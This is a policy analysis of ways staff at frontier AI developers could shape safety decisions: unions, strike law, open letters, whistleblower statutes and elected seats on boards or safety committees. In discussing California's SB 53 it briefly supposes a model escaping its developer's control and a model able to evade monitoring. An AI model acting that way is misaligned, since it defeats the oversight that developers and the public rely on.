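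Resignations are stronger evidence of conviction than survey answers, because supporting a safety practice in a survey requires no sacrifice. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The A.V. Club reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had resigned in recent months over what they saw as irresponsible handling of AI. However, not every departure is a protest. OpenAI's AI ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, left in 2026 after less than a year, and CTech's report gave no reason.

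People who leave on principle also leave over different issues. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes a research scientist's failed campaign against a military contract at the company. Liguori also left over military work. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American AI staff seemed more worried about AI's threat to human survival than about contracts with war departments. A candidate who promised to fight military contracts might win easily in London without having any particular view on whether a model was safe to release.

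Resignations also change who votes. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about its models. If 100 of them resign and the company replaces them with enthusiasts, the worried share of voters falls from 30% to 20%. According to the Brookings commentary, some AI developers are tempted to hire only "true believers". A developer that did so could hold a fair election and still get a representative who never raised objections.

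## What influence have AI staff gained through unions, open letters and whistleblower laws?

AI staff who object to a developer's decisions have tried organising unions, signing public letters and reporting dangers to the authorities. The results give some idea of how much influence staff have without a vote.

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI in drone operations. Google gave up the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. Alphabet removed that promise in February 2025, and staff at DeepMind's London office began to organise, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026).

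The campaign became public after Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". On 5 May, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and the union Unite asked Google to recognise them. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that staff wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries using its AI and to restore the 2018 promise. They also wanted an independent ethics oversight body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher hoped the union could win "a seat at the table" in ethics reviews, in deployment decisions or even on Alphabet's board.

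The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that 98% backed the request for union recognition in a vote among CWU members at DeepMind. Some reports gave the impression that DeepMind's staff as a whole had already voted to unionise. The union did not say how many people voted. If 150 members had voted, for example, 98% would be 147 people in an office of more than 1,000.

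Google turned the unions down on 19 May, the last day the law allowed for a reply if their letter arrived on 5 May. A spokesperson said the company had declined to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", but had offered to meet through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). The unions had little choice but to accept, because a union that rejects or ignores a prompt offer of Acas talks loses its right to take the employer to the next stage.

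The talks went badly. WIRED reported that at the first meeting a DeepMind employee read out a letter complaining that the company had treated staff as "a problem handed off to HR", and that human resources representatives interrupted the reading twice. John Chadfield of the CWU later called management's approach a "box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who opposed a union as well as to those who wanted one.

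On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the independent tribunal that decides recognition cases. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that staff would vote soon, but nobody had announced a date, and the CAC did not appear to have ordered a ballot.

Estimates of how many people could vote also differ. Steinhorn put the number at 1,200, which she said was the size of the London office. Bot Mutiny put it at roughly 1,000 staff "in product-focused roles", so the application may cover only part of the office, possibly leaving out some of the researchers who study the models' dangers. The CAC will use the number from the list of workers Google must give it.

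### How statutory recognition works

Statutory recognition is the procedure by which a British union can compel an employer to bargain with it. The DeepMind application falls under rules that took effect on 30 October 2026, which the Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition* describes in detail:

1. The union writes to the employer and identifies the bargaining unit, the group of workers it wants to represent. The employer has ten working days to reply. If it is willing to negotiate, the two sides get another 20, or longer if they agree.
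2. If they do not reach a deal, the union can apply to the CAC. A panel of three has ten working days to decide whether to accept the application. The employer must have at least 21 workers, and at least 10% of the bargaining unit must belong to the union.
3. Once the panel accepts the application, the union can ask for access to the workers. Neither side may threaten people or pay them to vote a particular way.
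4. The two sides have 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. If they cannot, the panel decides, and its first concern must be whether the unit is compatible with effective management.
5. If most of the unit already belong to the union, the panel normally grants recognition without a ballot. Otherwise it arranges a secret ballot, which the union wins with a majority of the votes cast.
6. The two sides then agree on how to bargain. If they fail, the CAC can impose a procedure that the courts will enforce.

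If each stage of the DeepMind case takes its full standard time, the ballot would take place around late February 2027, though the panel can extend most of the deadlines.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made union recognition easier to win. Until 6 April 2026, a union had to show that most of the bargaining unit would probably support recognition, and then win the votes of at least 40% of the whole unit in a ballot (Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026)). In a unit of 1,000 where 600 people voted, the union would have needed 400 votes, but it now needs only a majority of those voting, or 301. Ministers can also lower the 10% membership test to as little as 2%, according to A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar*, so 20 members could be enough to start a case in a unit of 1,000.

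The fourth step can cause a lot of trouble. The CWU's technology branch is also seeking recognition for the British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. That case went to a CAC hearing in October because the two sides disagreed about the place of managers in the unit (Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026)). A similar dispute at DeepMind could affect many experienced researchers, since they often lead teams.

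Most applications for union recognition do not end in a ballot. The Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) records 76 new applications in the year to March 2026, but only 11 ballots. Unions won recognition without a ballot in 16 cases, and another 19 ended in voluntary agreements. An application can therefore restart negotiations.

Unions can also lose recognition votes. In November 2026, days after the launch of Grand Theft Auto VI, workers at the games company Rockstar voted against a recognition deal (Kerr, 2026, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*). Under the statutory procedure, a union that loses a ballot cannot apply again for recognition in substantially the same bargaining unit for three years.

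Acceptance of an application alone also starts a three-year bar on repeat applications. The CWU and Unite had already brought a case against Google UK, on which the CAC published decisions in 2025 (Central Arbitration Committee, *CAC Outcome*, 2025). Unite sought signatures from all the company's British staff in its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*. If the earlier case also covered all those staff, the DeepMind unit is much smaller and the bar should not apply.

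### A second union at Google

Ten days before the DeepMind application, a different union, Prospect, announced an access agreement with Google. Prospect can contact British staff in person and online and hold sessions about union membership at offices including the King's Cross headquarters.

Unions gained a legal right of access to workplaces on 30 October, and employers that keep refusing can be fined up to £500,000. The union Prospect has signed an access agreement with Google, after a similar deal with Meta in September. Google presented the agreement as a way to comply with the law while "preserving the respectful, direct dialogue our culture is built on" (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

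Access lets a union recruit but does not oblige Google to negotiate. Prospect hopes to sign up enough of Google's 7,000 or more British staff to seek recognition, through which it wants to influence pay, flexible working and how the company introduces AI (Stan, 2026, in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). That last aim concerns AI in Google's own workplaces rather than decisions about whether a model is safe to release.

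Having two unions at one company creates a risk for both, because the CAC cannot accept an application if another union already has an agreement to bargain for even one worker in the proposed unit. There are exceptions when the recognised union is not independent of the employer, but Prospect is independent. Google could therefore block the other unions by voluntarily recognising Prospect for a group that included DeepMind staff before the CAC accepted their application. There is no sign that Google plans to do this, and the TUC's rules discourage its member unions from undercutting each other.

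### What Google would have to discuss

If the unions win, Google will have to bargain with them over pay, hours and holidays, and consult them about training. It could still refuse to discuss military contracts, an ethics body or the safety of a new model. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind has already argued that staff cannot use bargaining to decide which contracts and technologies they work on. DeepMind is right that the law cannot force it to bargain over those decisions, and the unions' own petition asked only for bargaining on pay, hours and holidays.

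Google could still voluntarily agree to negotiate on any other subject, including a staff seat on the council that reviews safety cases. The unions could offer to accept a smaller pay rise in return for a right to refuse military work, which highly paid researchers might find a good bargain. But Google would have to negotiate without having to agree, so it could hold talks every year and concede nothing.

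Recognition would also let the unions appoint safety representatives, but they could investigate an AI model only if it endangered the staff themselves.

The law protects some refusals to work. An employer may not dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect themselves or other people from a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants*, a 1999 case about a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other people" could include the public. An engineer who refused to release a model could try the same argument, but would find it much harder than the chef to prove that the danger was imminent, since a model may do no harm for months, or ever.

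### Can staff strike over how others use their work?

A British union can call a strike without the employer's recognition, but it needs a trade dispute to be safe from legal action by the employer. The leading case on morally objectionable work is *BBC v Hearn*, from 1977. The BBC was about to broadcast the FA Cup final by satellite to countries that included South Africa. The Association of Broadcasting Staff objected to apartheid, and its leader, Tony Hearn, threatened that members would stop the broadcast unless the BBC cut off South Africa. The Court of Appeal granted an injunction against the union. It held that there was no trade dispute, because the union was objecting to where the match would be shown, not to its members' conditions of employment.

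Lord Denning, one of the judges, described how the union might have stayed within the law. It could have asked for a term in its members' contracts saying that they need not take part in broadcasts to South Africa. If the BBC had refused, the disagreement could have become a trade dispute.

At DeepMind, a strike to make Google cancel its military contracts would resemble Hearn's threat and would probably be unlawful, whereas a strike for a contractual right to refuse military work would resemble Denning's alternative. In *P v NASUWT* (2003), teachers had refused to teach a disruptive pupil, and the House of Lords held that their dispute over the head teacher's instruction to teach him concerned their terms of employment. A dispute about what employees must do is therefore easier to defend than one about which customers the employer may sell to.

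But a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment just by demanding a new contract term, as Lord Cross warned in the 1982 case *Universe Tankships*. Parliament tightened the test the same year, and a trade dispute must now relate "wholly or mainly" to employment matters such as conditions, duties or dismissals. DeepMind's organisers have told journalists that they intend to demand an end to the military contracts, and Google's lawyers would quote that if a strike went to court.

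The same test would make it risky to strike for an elected seat on a safety committee. A dispute about consultation arrangements can meet the test only if the consultation concerns employment matters, and the release of a model that might hurt the public probably isn't one. The CWU has also talked of "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini. Staff who joined one without a lawful dispute and a proper ballot could lose their jobs and have little legal protection.

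Even so, the law lets staff strike over more subjects than it makes employers bargain over. For example, employers don't have to bargain over a right to refuse work on moral grounds, but a strike to win that right may well be lawful.

### Did the open letters work?

AI staff have written many open letters, because a letter needs no tribunal or ballot. The 2018 protest at Google over Project Maven was the most successful at changing what a company did. But Google's resulting promise not to develop AI for weapons lasted less than seven years, and the company could drop it without asking the staff who had won it.

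Later letters on military work achieved less. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed one that asked the company to end military use of its technology and set up a new governance body to prevent it. Three months later, some told *Time* magazine that they had received no meaningful response. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon anyway. Google also signed a Pentagon deal, although more than 600 of its employees had urged it not to in April.

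Google's size is part of the explanation. Six hundred people are well under 1% of Alphabet's workforce, while more than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the November 2023 letter threatening to leave. Agreeing to the staff's demands had also become riskier for Google. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar contracts, and the Pentagon had ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products after Anthropic refused. Current and former Google staff told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the technology industry had weakened their position since 2018.

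The letter most relevant to safety oversight is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024. It had 13 signatories, 11 of them current or former OpenAI staff and the other two from Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked developers to:

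- stop using contracts to suppress criticism about risks
- provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed

OpenAI had partly met the first request just before the letter appeared, by dropping its non-disparagement terms. Several developers now have anonymous reporting routes like those sought in the second request, but these mostly lead to managers or directors. No frontier developer appears to have fully accepted the last request. It is also the hardest to accept, because an employee who was wrong about the danger could publish valuable secrets or instructions that helped an attacker.

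The letter may have had more effect on legislators. That September more than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that combined safety duties with whistleblower protections. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that kept protections for some whistleblowers. Those protections are harder for a company to withdraw than a promise on its website. Legislators had their own reasons to act, so staff can claim only part of the credit.

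### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. Britain has no whistleblower law specific to AI, but its general rules, which date from 1998, are broader than either in some ways.

| | California's SB 53 | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
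| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others with a work connection | Employees and most other workers, from their first day |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, or danger to anyone's health or safety, if reporting is in the public interest |
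| Where they can report it | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues | An internal channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases | The employer or an approved regulator; the press under stricter conditions |
| Main gaps | Most engineers; smaller dangers; disclosures to the press | Dangers that break no EU law; systems used only for military purposes | No general regulator for frontier AI; disclosures that are themselves crimes |

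SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A model persuading a few vulnerable users to harm themselves would not qualify. The limit on who is protected may be a bigger problem, because an engineer who works on a model's speed and happens to find that it can evade monitoring may not count as responsible for managing risk. Other Californian laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, but the model's behaviour may not be illegal.

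SB 53's rule on internal reports may be its most useful part for a board. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and tell their directors and officers about the reports at least every quarter. This gives directors some information that managers have not chosen for them, though a quarterly update may come too late if a release is imminent.

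British law would better protect an engineer in London whose model has passed every test but seems dangerous. It can protect the engineer for reporting a reasonable belief that the model endangers someone's health or safety, even if that person lives abroad. The engineer does not have to show that anyone has broken a rule or that dozens of people might die, and a contract cannot remove the protection. But the engineer would normally have to go first to the employer or to a regulator responsible for the problem. Going straight to a newspaper is much riskier, because a tribunal would ask whether the engineer had tried other routes first or had good reason not to, and whether publication was reasonable.

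Whistleblower laws protect staff even less when their concerns are about military work. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence or national security, and a British employee who broke the Official Secrets Act would normally lose whistleblower protection. Many of the DeepMind staff's complaints also concern contracts that Google may lawfully sign, so an employee who thinks such a contract deeply wrong may have nothing to report under these laws.

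Whistleblower laws mostly help after someone's career has already been damaged. A dismissed British whistleblower can claim compensation without the usual upper limit, but a case can take years and the employer rarely has to take the person back. An employment tribunal has no power to stop the developer from releasing the model in the meantime.

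## Could an AI developer lawfully give staff an elected seat?

Unions, open letters and whistleblower laws let staff object to decisions that other people make. In both Britain and the US, an AI developer may lawfully give staff a vote on those decisions if its owners agree. However, owners can easily cancel some of these arrangements, and one common kind of staff committee can be illegal in the US.

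### Elections in a British company's articles

A British company can write staff elections into its articles. The Companies Act largely lets the articles determine who appoints directors, and shareholders with 75% of the votes can change the articles.

Shareholders could easily remove the elected director, because section 168 of the Act lets them dismiss any director by a simple majority, whatever the articles say. A company can entrench an article so that changing it needs more than the usual 75% of votes, but shareholders can still change it if they all agree, so a parent company that is the only shareholder could change it alone.

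A trust that held a share on behalf of staff would help protect the elected seat. In *Bushell v Faith* (1970), the House of Lords accepted articles that gave a director's shares extra votes on any motion to remove that director. A developer could give the trust's share enough votes to defeat a motion to remove the elected director. The parent also could not undo an entrenched article alone, because it would no longer be the only shareholder.

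An elected employee need not be a director. Under the standard articles for UK private companies, directors can delegate their powers to any person or committee, so a developer could give an elected researcher a seat on a safety committee with power to stop a release.

But neither kind of seat at a British subsidiary gives staff a say in its American parent's decisions, unless the parent agrees not to release certain models without the subsidiary's consent.

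### How British staff can force an election

British employees cannot compel a company to give them a board seat, but they can compel it to hold elections for a body that it must consult. The *Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004* apply to employers with at least 50 employees. The Central Arbitration Committee's *The Information and Consultation Regulations* explains the procedure:

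1. At least 2% of the employees ask for consultation arrangements, all within six months. The number must be at least 15 and need never exceed 2,500. They can write to the CAC instead of the employer, and it will check the numbers without revealing their names.
2. The employer has three months to start negotiating with representatives whom the staff have elected or helped to appoint. The two sides then have six months to agree, or longer if both want it.
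3. If the employer refuses to negotiate, a standard set of rules applies no later than six months after the request. If the talks fail, the rules apply no later than six months after the deadline for agreement.
4. Before the standard rules start, the employer must hold a ballot. Staff elect one representative for every 50 employees or part of 50, with a minimum of two and a maximum of 25.

*The Employment Rights (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations 2019* cut the trigger from 10%, the figure in older accounts, to 2% from April 2020. An employer with 1,200 staff must now act when 24 people ask, instead of 120. The count covers the whole employer, not one office, so if DeepMind's staff were employed by a company with 7,000 British staff, they would need 140 requests.

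If an employer already has a written consultation agreement that covers all its staff and has their approval, it can put the request to a vote if fewer than 40% of employees made it. The request then needs the support of a majority of those voting and at least 40% of all employees. If it fails, staff must wait three years before trying again.

Under the standard rules, the employer must inform the representatives about the business's activities and finances, and inform and consult them about jobs, especially if any are at risk. It must also consult them, "with a view to reaching agreement", about decisions likely to cause substantial changes to contracts or the way work is organised. Releasing a dangerous model may not change contracts or the way work is organised, so the employer might only have to mention it as part of the company's plans. Staff could ask for a wider agreement that covered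 model safety, but an employer that disliked the idea could let the talks fail and accept the narrower standard rules.

One provision, unusually helpful to staff at a subsidiary, prevents the subsidiary from using its parent company's failure to provide the necessary information as an excuse for not consulting them. But any employer can withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the business, and the Central Arbitration Committee decides disputes about whether it would.

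Enforcement is weak. If an employer breaks the rules, the CAC can order it to comply, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal can then impose a penalty of up to £75,000, which goes to the government. That is about what the best-paid AI researchers earn in a week. The CAC's order cannot delay anything the employer proposes to do, so a developer could release a model without consulting anyone and pay the penalty later.

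Few employees have used these rights, as the government acknowledged when it lowered the threshold, according to the law firm Clarkslegal. For staff at AI developers, the most useful part may be the election, which would give them representatives with a mandate from their colleagues and a legal right to meet management.

### Shares and committees in Delaware

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are Delaware corporations. Shareholders normally elect the directors of a Delaware company, so to take part, employees need to own shares or have someone hold shares for them. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a company's charter can give any class of shares the right to elect one or more directors. Anthropic's trust elects directors this way.

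A developer could create a single staff share, place it in a trust and require the trustee to vote for whoever won a ballot of employees. Each employee would have one vote, however many ordinary shares they owned. The charter could give the elected director more than one vote, on committees as well as the full board.

Delaware law would protect this director better than British law would. In Delaware, only the holders of the class that elected a director can remove them without cause, so the trustee would have to agree to such a removal, presumably after another ballot. The other shareholders would also normally need the trustee's consent to change the charter in a way that harmed the staff share's special rights.

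Delaware is stricter about committees. A committee can exercise the board's powers only if all its members are directors. An employee who is not a director therefore cannot be a voting member of a board committee that can block a release. This rule does not cover advisory committees, so a board can appoint anyone to one.

One way around the restriction is for executives to share their own authority with a group below the board, as Google has done with the councils that review safety cases. That group can include ordinary employees, though the board could still overrule it. The other way is open to the OpenAI Foundation. Because the Foundation has no shareholders, Delaware lets its charter depart from the usual rules on how its board works, so it could in principle add an elected employee to its Safety and Security Committee. The attorneys general of California and Delaware would probably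 want a say in that change.

Even non-binding advice can have some legal effect. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and suitable experts. If an elected panel warned in writing that a model was dangerous, and the directors accepted executives' reassurances without looking into the disagreement, the directors would probably find it harder to claim that protection.

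### Why the US bans some staff committees

An American employer can break the law by setting up a staff committee, because section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to "dominate or interfere with" a labour organisation, or to give it financial or other support. Congress passed the Act in 1935, after many employers had created compliant "company unions" to keep real unions out. These unions covered more than a million employees by 1934, according to an opinion reprinted by Open Casebook.

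Congress defined "labour organisation" broadly, to include any committee in which employees participate and which exists at least partly to deal with the employer about grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work. Such a committee does not need members, officers or dues.

The leading case is the National Labor Relations Board's *Electromation, Inc* (1992). Electromation, an electrical parts maker in Indiana, had about 200 employees and no union. After it cut an attendance bonus, 68 employees signed a petition. Managers responded by setting up five "action committees" on subjects such as absenteeism, pay and the bonus. Employees signed up to join, met managers during working hours and were supposed to collect ideas from colleagues. When one committee proposed a new bonus scheme, the company's controller, who sat on it, said it was too expensive, so the employees devised a cheaper one.

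The Board ruled that the committees were labour organisations because they dealt with the company. It defined "dealing with" as making proposals that managers then considered. The company dominated the committees because it had created them and decided what they did. It made no difference that managers had apparently not known about a union campaign when they set up the committees. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1994.

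### What du Pont's safety committees could not do

The Board applied the same test to safety at the chemical company du Pont in 1993. *Safe and Sound* (Watchman, 1994) describes the safety committees and safety conferences that du Pont had set up at a plant with a union. The committees made proposals and awarded prizes for safe work. Managers chose the employee members, could veto a committee's decisions and could abolish it at will, so the Board ordered du Pont to disband the committees. At the conferences, employees offered ideas as individuals. The Board allowed the conferences because nobody was representing anyone else or negotiating.

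FindLaw's *Employee Participation Programs Put Employers At Risk* describes a later ruling under which a safety committee could lawfully report and correct hazards, but not review safety rules and propose changes to managers. In 2001 the Board approved committees at Crown Cork, one of which dealt with safety. According to the newsletter *Labor Relations* (2001), the company had delegated real managerial authority to the committees, so they were doing managers' work instead of making proposals to managers.

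A committee that can stop a release may be legally safer than one that can only recommend stopping it, though a cautious company might expect the reverse. Advice followed by a management decision is close to what the Board calls "dealing".

A committee on model safety has the better defence that it does not deal with conditions of work at all. In *Electromation and Du Pont* (1994), Dennis Devaney, a member of the Board that decided both cases, saw a strong argument that the ban does not cover a committee that discusses only subjects on which employers have no duty to bargain. Whether a model could help someone make a weapon is probably one of those subjects. But a single forbidden purpose is enough to bring a committee under the ban, and a safety committee could easily take one on. If testers say they missed a dangerous behaviour because they were working 80-hour weeks, the obvious remedy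 is to reduce their hours.

A developer could reduce the risk by letting employees design the arrangement. The Board does not find domination where employees decide an organisation's structure, even if the employer could influence it. Devaney notes that three appeals courts have also rejected findings against employers where staff had the idea for a committee. Elections would help show the committee's independence, but they would also make it clearer that its members represented their colleagues. A developer should be careful about paying for the committee's lawyers or experts, since that might count as financial support, but it can pay employees for time spent conferring with managers.

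If a developer violated the ban, the Board would normally order it to disband the committee rather than fine it. Congress voted to relax the ban in 1996, but President Clinton vetoed the bill.

Section 8(a)(2) does not rule out elected safety committees. When Watchman was writing, Washington state, where several AI developers have offices, required firms with at least 11 employees to have them, and more than 95% of the businesses that inspectors visited complied. These committees dealt with hazards to staff. Watchman describes a grocery chain there that set up committees with elected members in all 25 stores in 1989 and cut injury claims by almost 40% in three years. At a Nebraska meatpacking plant, the company picked the employee members and the committee rarely met. A machine there cut off one worker's hand, and the following year it killed another. Watchman was a Senate lawyer arguing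 for compulsory committees, and two hand-picked examples cannot show that elections made the difference.

### Which staff does the Act exclude?

The National Labor Relations Act covers engineers and researchers, however well paid, unless they fall into an excluded group. The most relevant group is supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct others. Many senior researchers lead teams, so they may count as supervisors. The Act also excludes independent contractors, and the Supreme Court has excluded managers who shape company policy and some staff who handle confidential labour relations work.

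These exclusions do not stop a company from letting everyone vote in its own election, but they do affect who is protected from retaliation. The Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but a company can generally dismiss a supervisor for joining them. A developer could avoid section 8(a)(2) by allowing only supervisors and managers on a committee, but that would leave out junior engineers who test the models.

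Staff who have real power can also lose their right to bargain through a union. In *NLRB v Yeshiva University* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that the university's professors were managers, because they largely decided its courses, grading and admissions, and so had no right to make the university bargain with their union. One elected seat would hardly make managers of a thousand AI researchers, but the person who held it might count as one.

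### Chrysler, United Airlines and the failed bills

American unions have sometimes won board seats by giving up pay. The United Auto Workers agreed to large concessions when Chrysler was close to bankruptcy, and the union's president, Douglas Fraser, joined Chrysler's board in 1980. Chrysler's workers did not elect him as a director. His successor at the union, Owen Bieber, later took the seat, but Chrysler dropped him in 1991 when it shrank its board.

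United Airlines gave staff a more secure place on the board than Chrysler had, because its charter guaranteed the unions' right to choose directors. Chrysler's seat had depended on the company's willingness to keep nominating someone. In 1994 most of United's employees accepted lower pay in return for 55% of the company's shares and three of the twelve board seats. Special classes of share gave the pilots' union, the machinists' union and salaried staff the right to choose one director each. The airline went bankrupt in 2002 and the employees' ordinary shares became worthless, but the two unions kept their seats.

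The pilots had bargaining power because they could ground the airline. AI researchers who can easily move to a rival may have similar power, but they would have to agree to use it to seek a seat instead of more pay or shares.

Massachusetts has let manufacturing companies give employees board seats since 1919, but the law is voluntary. Several bills in Congress would have gone further:

- The Reward Work Act, which Senator Tammy Baldwin introduced in 2018, would have let employees elect a third of the directors of every listed company, with one vote each. It would cover Alphabet, Meta and, since its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic, but not OpenAI, which has not listed its shares.
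- Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, from the same year, would have given employees at least 40% of the seats at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, listed or not.
- A 2022 Republican bill would have relaxed section 8(a)(2) and let staff at some large companies elect a board member who could not vote.

Congress has passed none of them. An earlier bill, the Comprehensive Occupational Safety and Health Reform Act, came closer to an elected safety seat. Democrats introduced it in 1991. It would have required a joint committee on workplace safety at every employer with at least 11 staff, and protected those committees from section 8(a)(2). The first version required secret ballots where there was no union, but committees in both houses weakened this to require only that employees "select" their representatives. Watchman records that the bill died in 1994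 without a vote in either full chamber.

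## How might an elected staff seat on a safety committee work, and where would it fail?

The failed bills in Congress dealt mostly with how many directors employees would elect, not with what an elected employee would need to judge whether a model is safe. Researchers and campaigners have made proposals for AI developers, but most lack detail. The practical details have to come from pension schemes, hospitals and companies that have tried something similar.

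### Proposals for AI developers

The Brookings commentary imagines employees electing a representative to the board, or setting up works councils to advise executives. Staff could then insist that a company consult the people a model might affect, or follow particular technical procedures. They could also agree on common approaches with staff at other companies, which might ease the fear that careful developers will lose to less careful rivals. The commentary's answer to employees who worry about slowing their own company down is that sharing power can make companies more competitive. The Finnish research on productivity gives this some support. But that argument suits a safety committee poorly, because the committee sometimes needs to slow the company down.

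The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests worker-run committees at OpenAI and Anthropic, with a say in decisions that managers usually make alone. The committees would include as many kinds of worker as possible, from elite engineers to support staff. One of the paper's models is the biotech firm Ginkgo Bioworks, which went public in 2021 with a class of employee stock that carried ten times the votes of ordinary stock. This is a poor model for a safety committee, because it gives the most votes to the employees with the most shares, who have the most to lose from a delay. The paper also warns that staff may lack information and cannot be relied on to serve the public when a few of them stand to make a fortune.

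The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras proposes a much bolder plan in *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025). AI companies would have a second chamber, elected by workers, alongside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and each could veto major strategic decisions. She argues that regulators will always know less than the people building AI, and learn it later. Seat belts could make cars safer because everyone knew what a car was for, but AI developers keep changing both their methods and their aims. She therefore wants the people who understand the work to take part in every important decision, and thinks protecting whistleblowers is not enough.

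The weakness of this plan is that a veto over strategic decisions would let staff block a decision to accept outside limits or postpone a training run, as well as a reckless release. In November 2023, a workers' chamber at OpenAI would presumably have used its power to keep Sam Altman as chief executive.

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a group of Amazon staff, has asked for working groups of non-managers with real control over whether and how their departments use AI, and over related layoffs. These groups would deal with AI in Amazon's own workplaces, not with dangerous models, but the rule excluding managers is worth copying for an elected staff seat on a safety committee.

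On 20 November 2026 Baroness Beeban Kidron was due to host a conference at the Palace of Westminster on workers' voice at frontier AI developers. The programme, Democratic Intelligence's *AI* (2026), lists places for 100 policymakers, developers' staff, union officials and scholars. The speakers included John Chadfield of the CWU and Yolanda Díaz, Spain's labour minister, and the day was to end with a public pledge. Ferreras helped to found the group that coordinated the conference.

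### Are staff more careful than their managers?

All these proposals assume that staff would make better decisions than the people who decide now. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI risk, have debated this in relation to unions. *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* argues that safety is less likely to lose out to profit when more people take part in a decision. One commenter replied that it is "not obvious" that workers care as much about safety as managers do. Another, who had talked to some employees of leading developers, suspected that workers care less than managers.

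In a second discussion, *Unions for AI safety?*, a supporter could not think of any union that had pushed for faster development. A critic answered that workers often campaign for their own safety but much less often against harm to others, such as air pollution. The critic added that cautious people tend to move to whichever company seems most careful, leaving fewer elsewhere. Companies might also stop hiring people who sound likely to slow things down. If this is right, elected seats would work worst at the developers that most need them.

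The supporters can take some encouragement from a July 2026 letter in which a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government for regulation (Washenko's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026)). The workers wanted a more cautious approach to AI development, and vice presidents at Meta and Google supported the letter (WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026)).

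A thousand people is a tiny share of these companies' combined workforce. Signing such a letter also differs from voting on a safety committee. Regulation would slow every developer, so a researcher can support it without putting their employer at a disadvantage. A delay imposed by the committee would slow only that employer, so the same researcher might well vote against it.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt at their companies. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to show staff winning a dispute with one of the company's most senior executives. Staff did both without elected seats, so a sceptic could reasonably ask why they need them. But this kind of influence depends on staff hearing about a decision in time and caring enough to protest. It also favours star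 researchers over a junior tester who finds a problem.

Nobody knows whether the average employee is more cautious than the average executive, and the answer may vary from company to company. It matters less if elected members can delay a release but cannot force one through, because a careful representative may then do a lot of good with little risk of harm from a careless one.

### Who votes and who can stand

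Each employee should have one vote, however many shares they own. Long-serving contractors could vote too, as they can in NHS foundation trusts. FirstGroup's scheme left out its North American staff, but an AI developer should include every office, because staff in San Francisco may build a model that staff in London test.

A single electorate would favour the largest department, so a developer could divide its staff into classes, as NHS trusts can. With three seats, it could reserve one for people who test models or build safeguards, one for other technical staff and one for everybody else. These groups would be very different sizes, which pension regulators might consider unfair because a pension board looks after every member's money. A safety committee mainly needs knowledge, so the NHS approach fits it better. Someone independent should draw the boundaries, because managers could otherwise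 put staff who challenge them in the largest group, where their votes would carry less weight.

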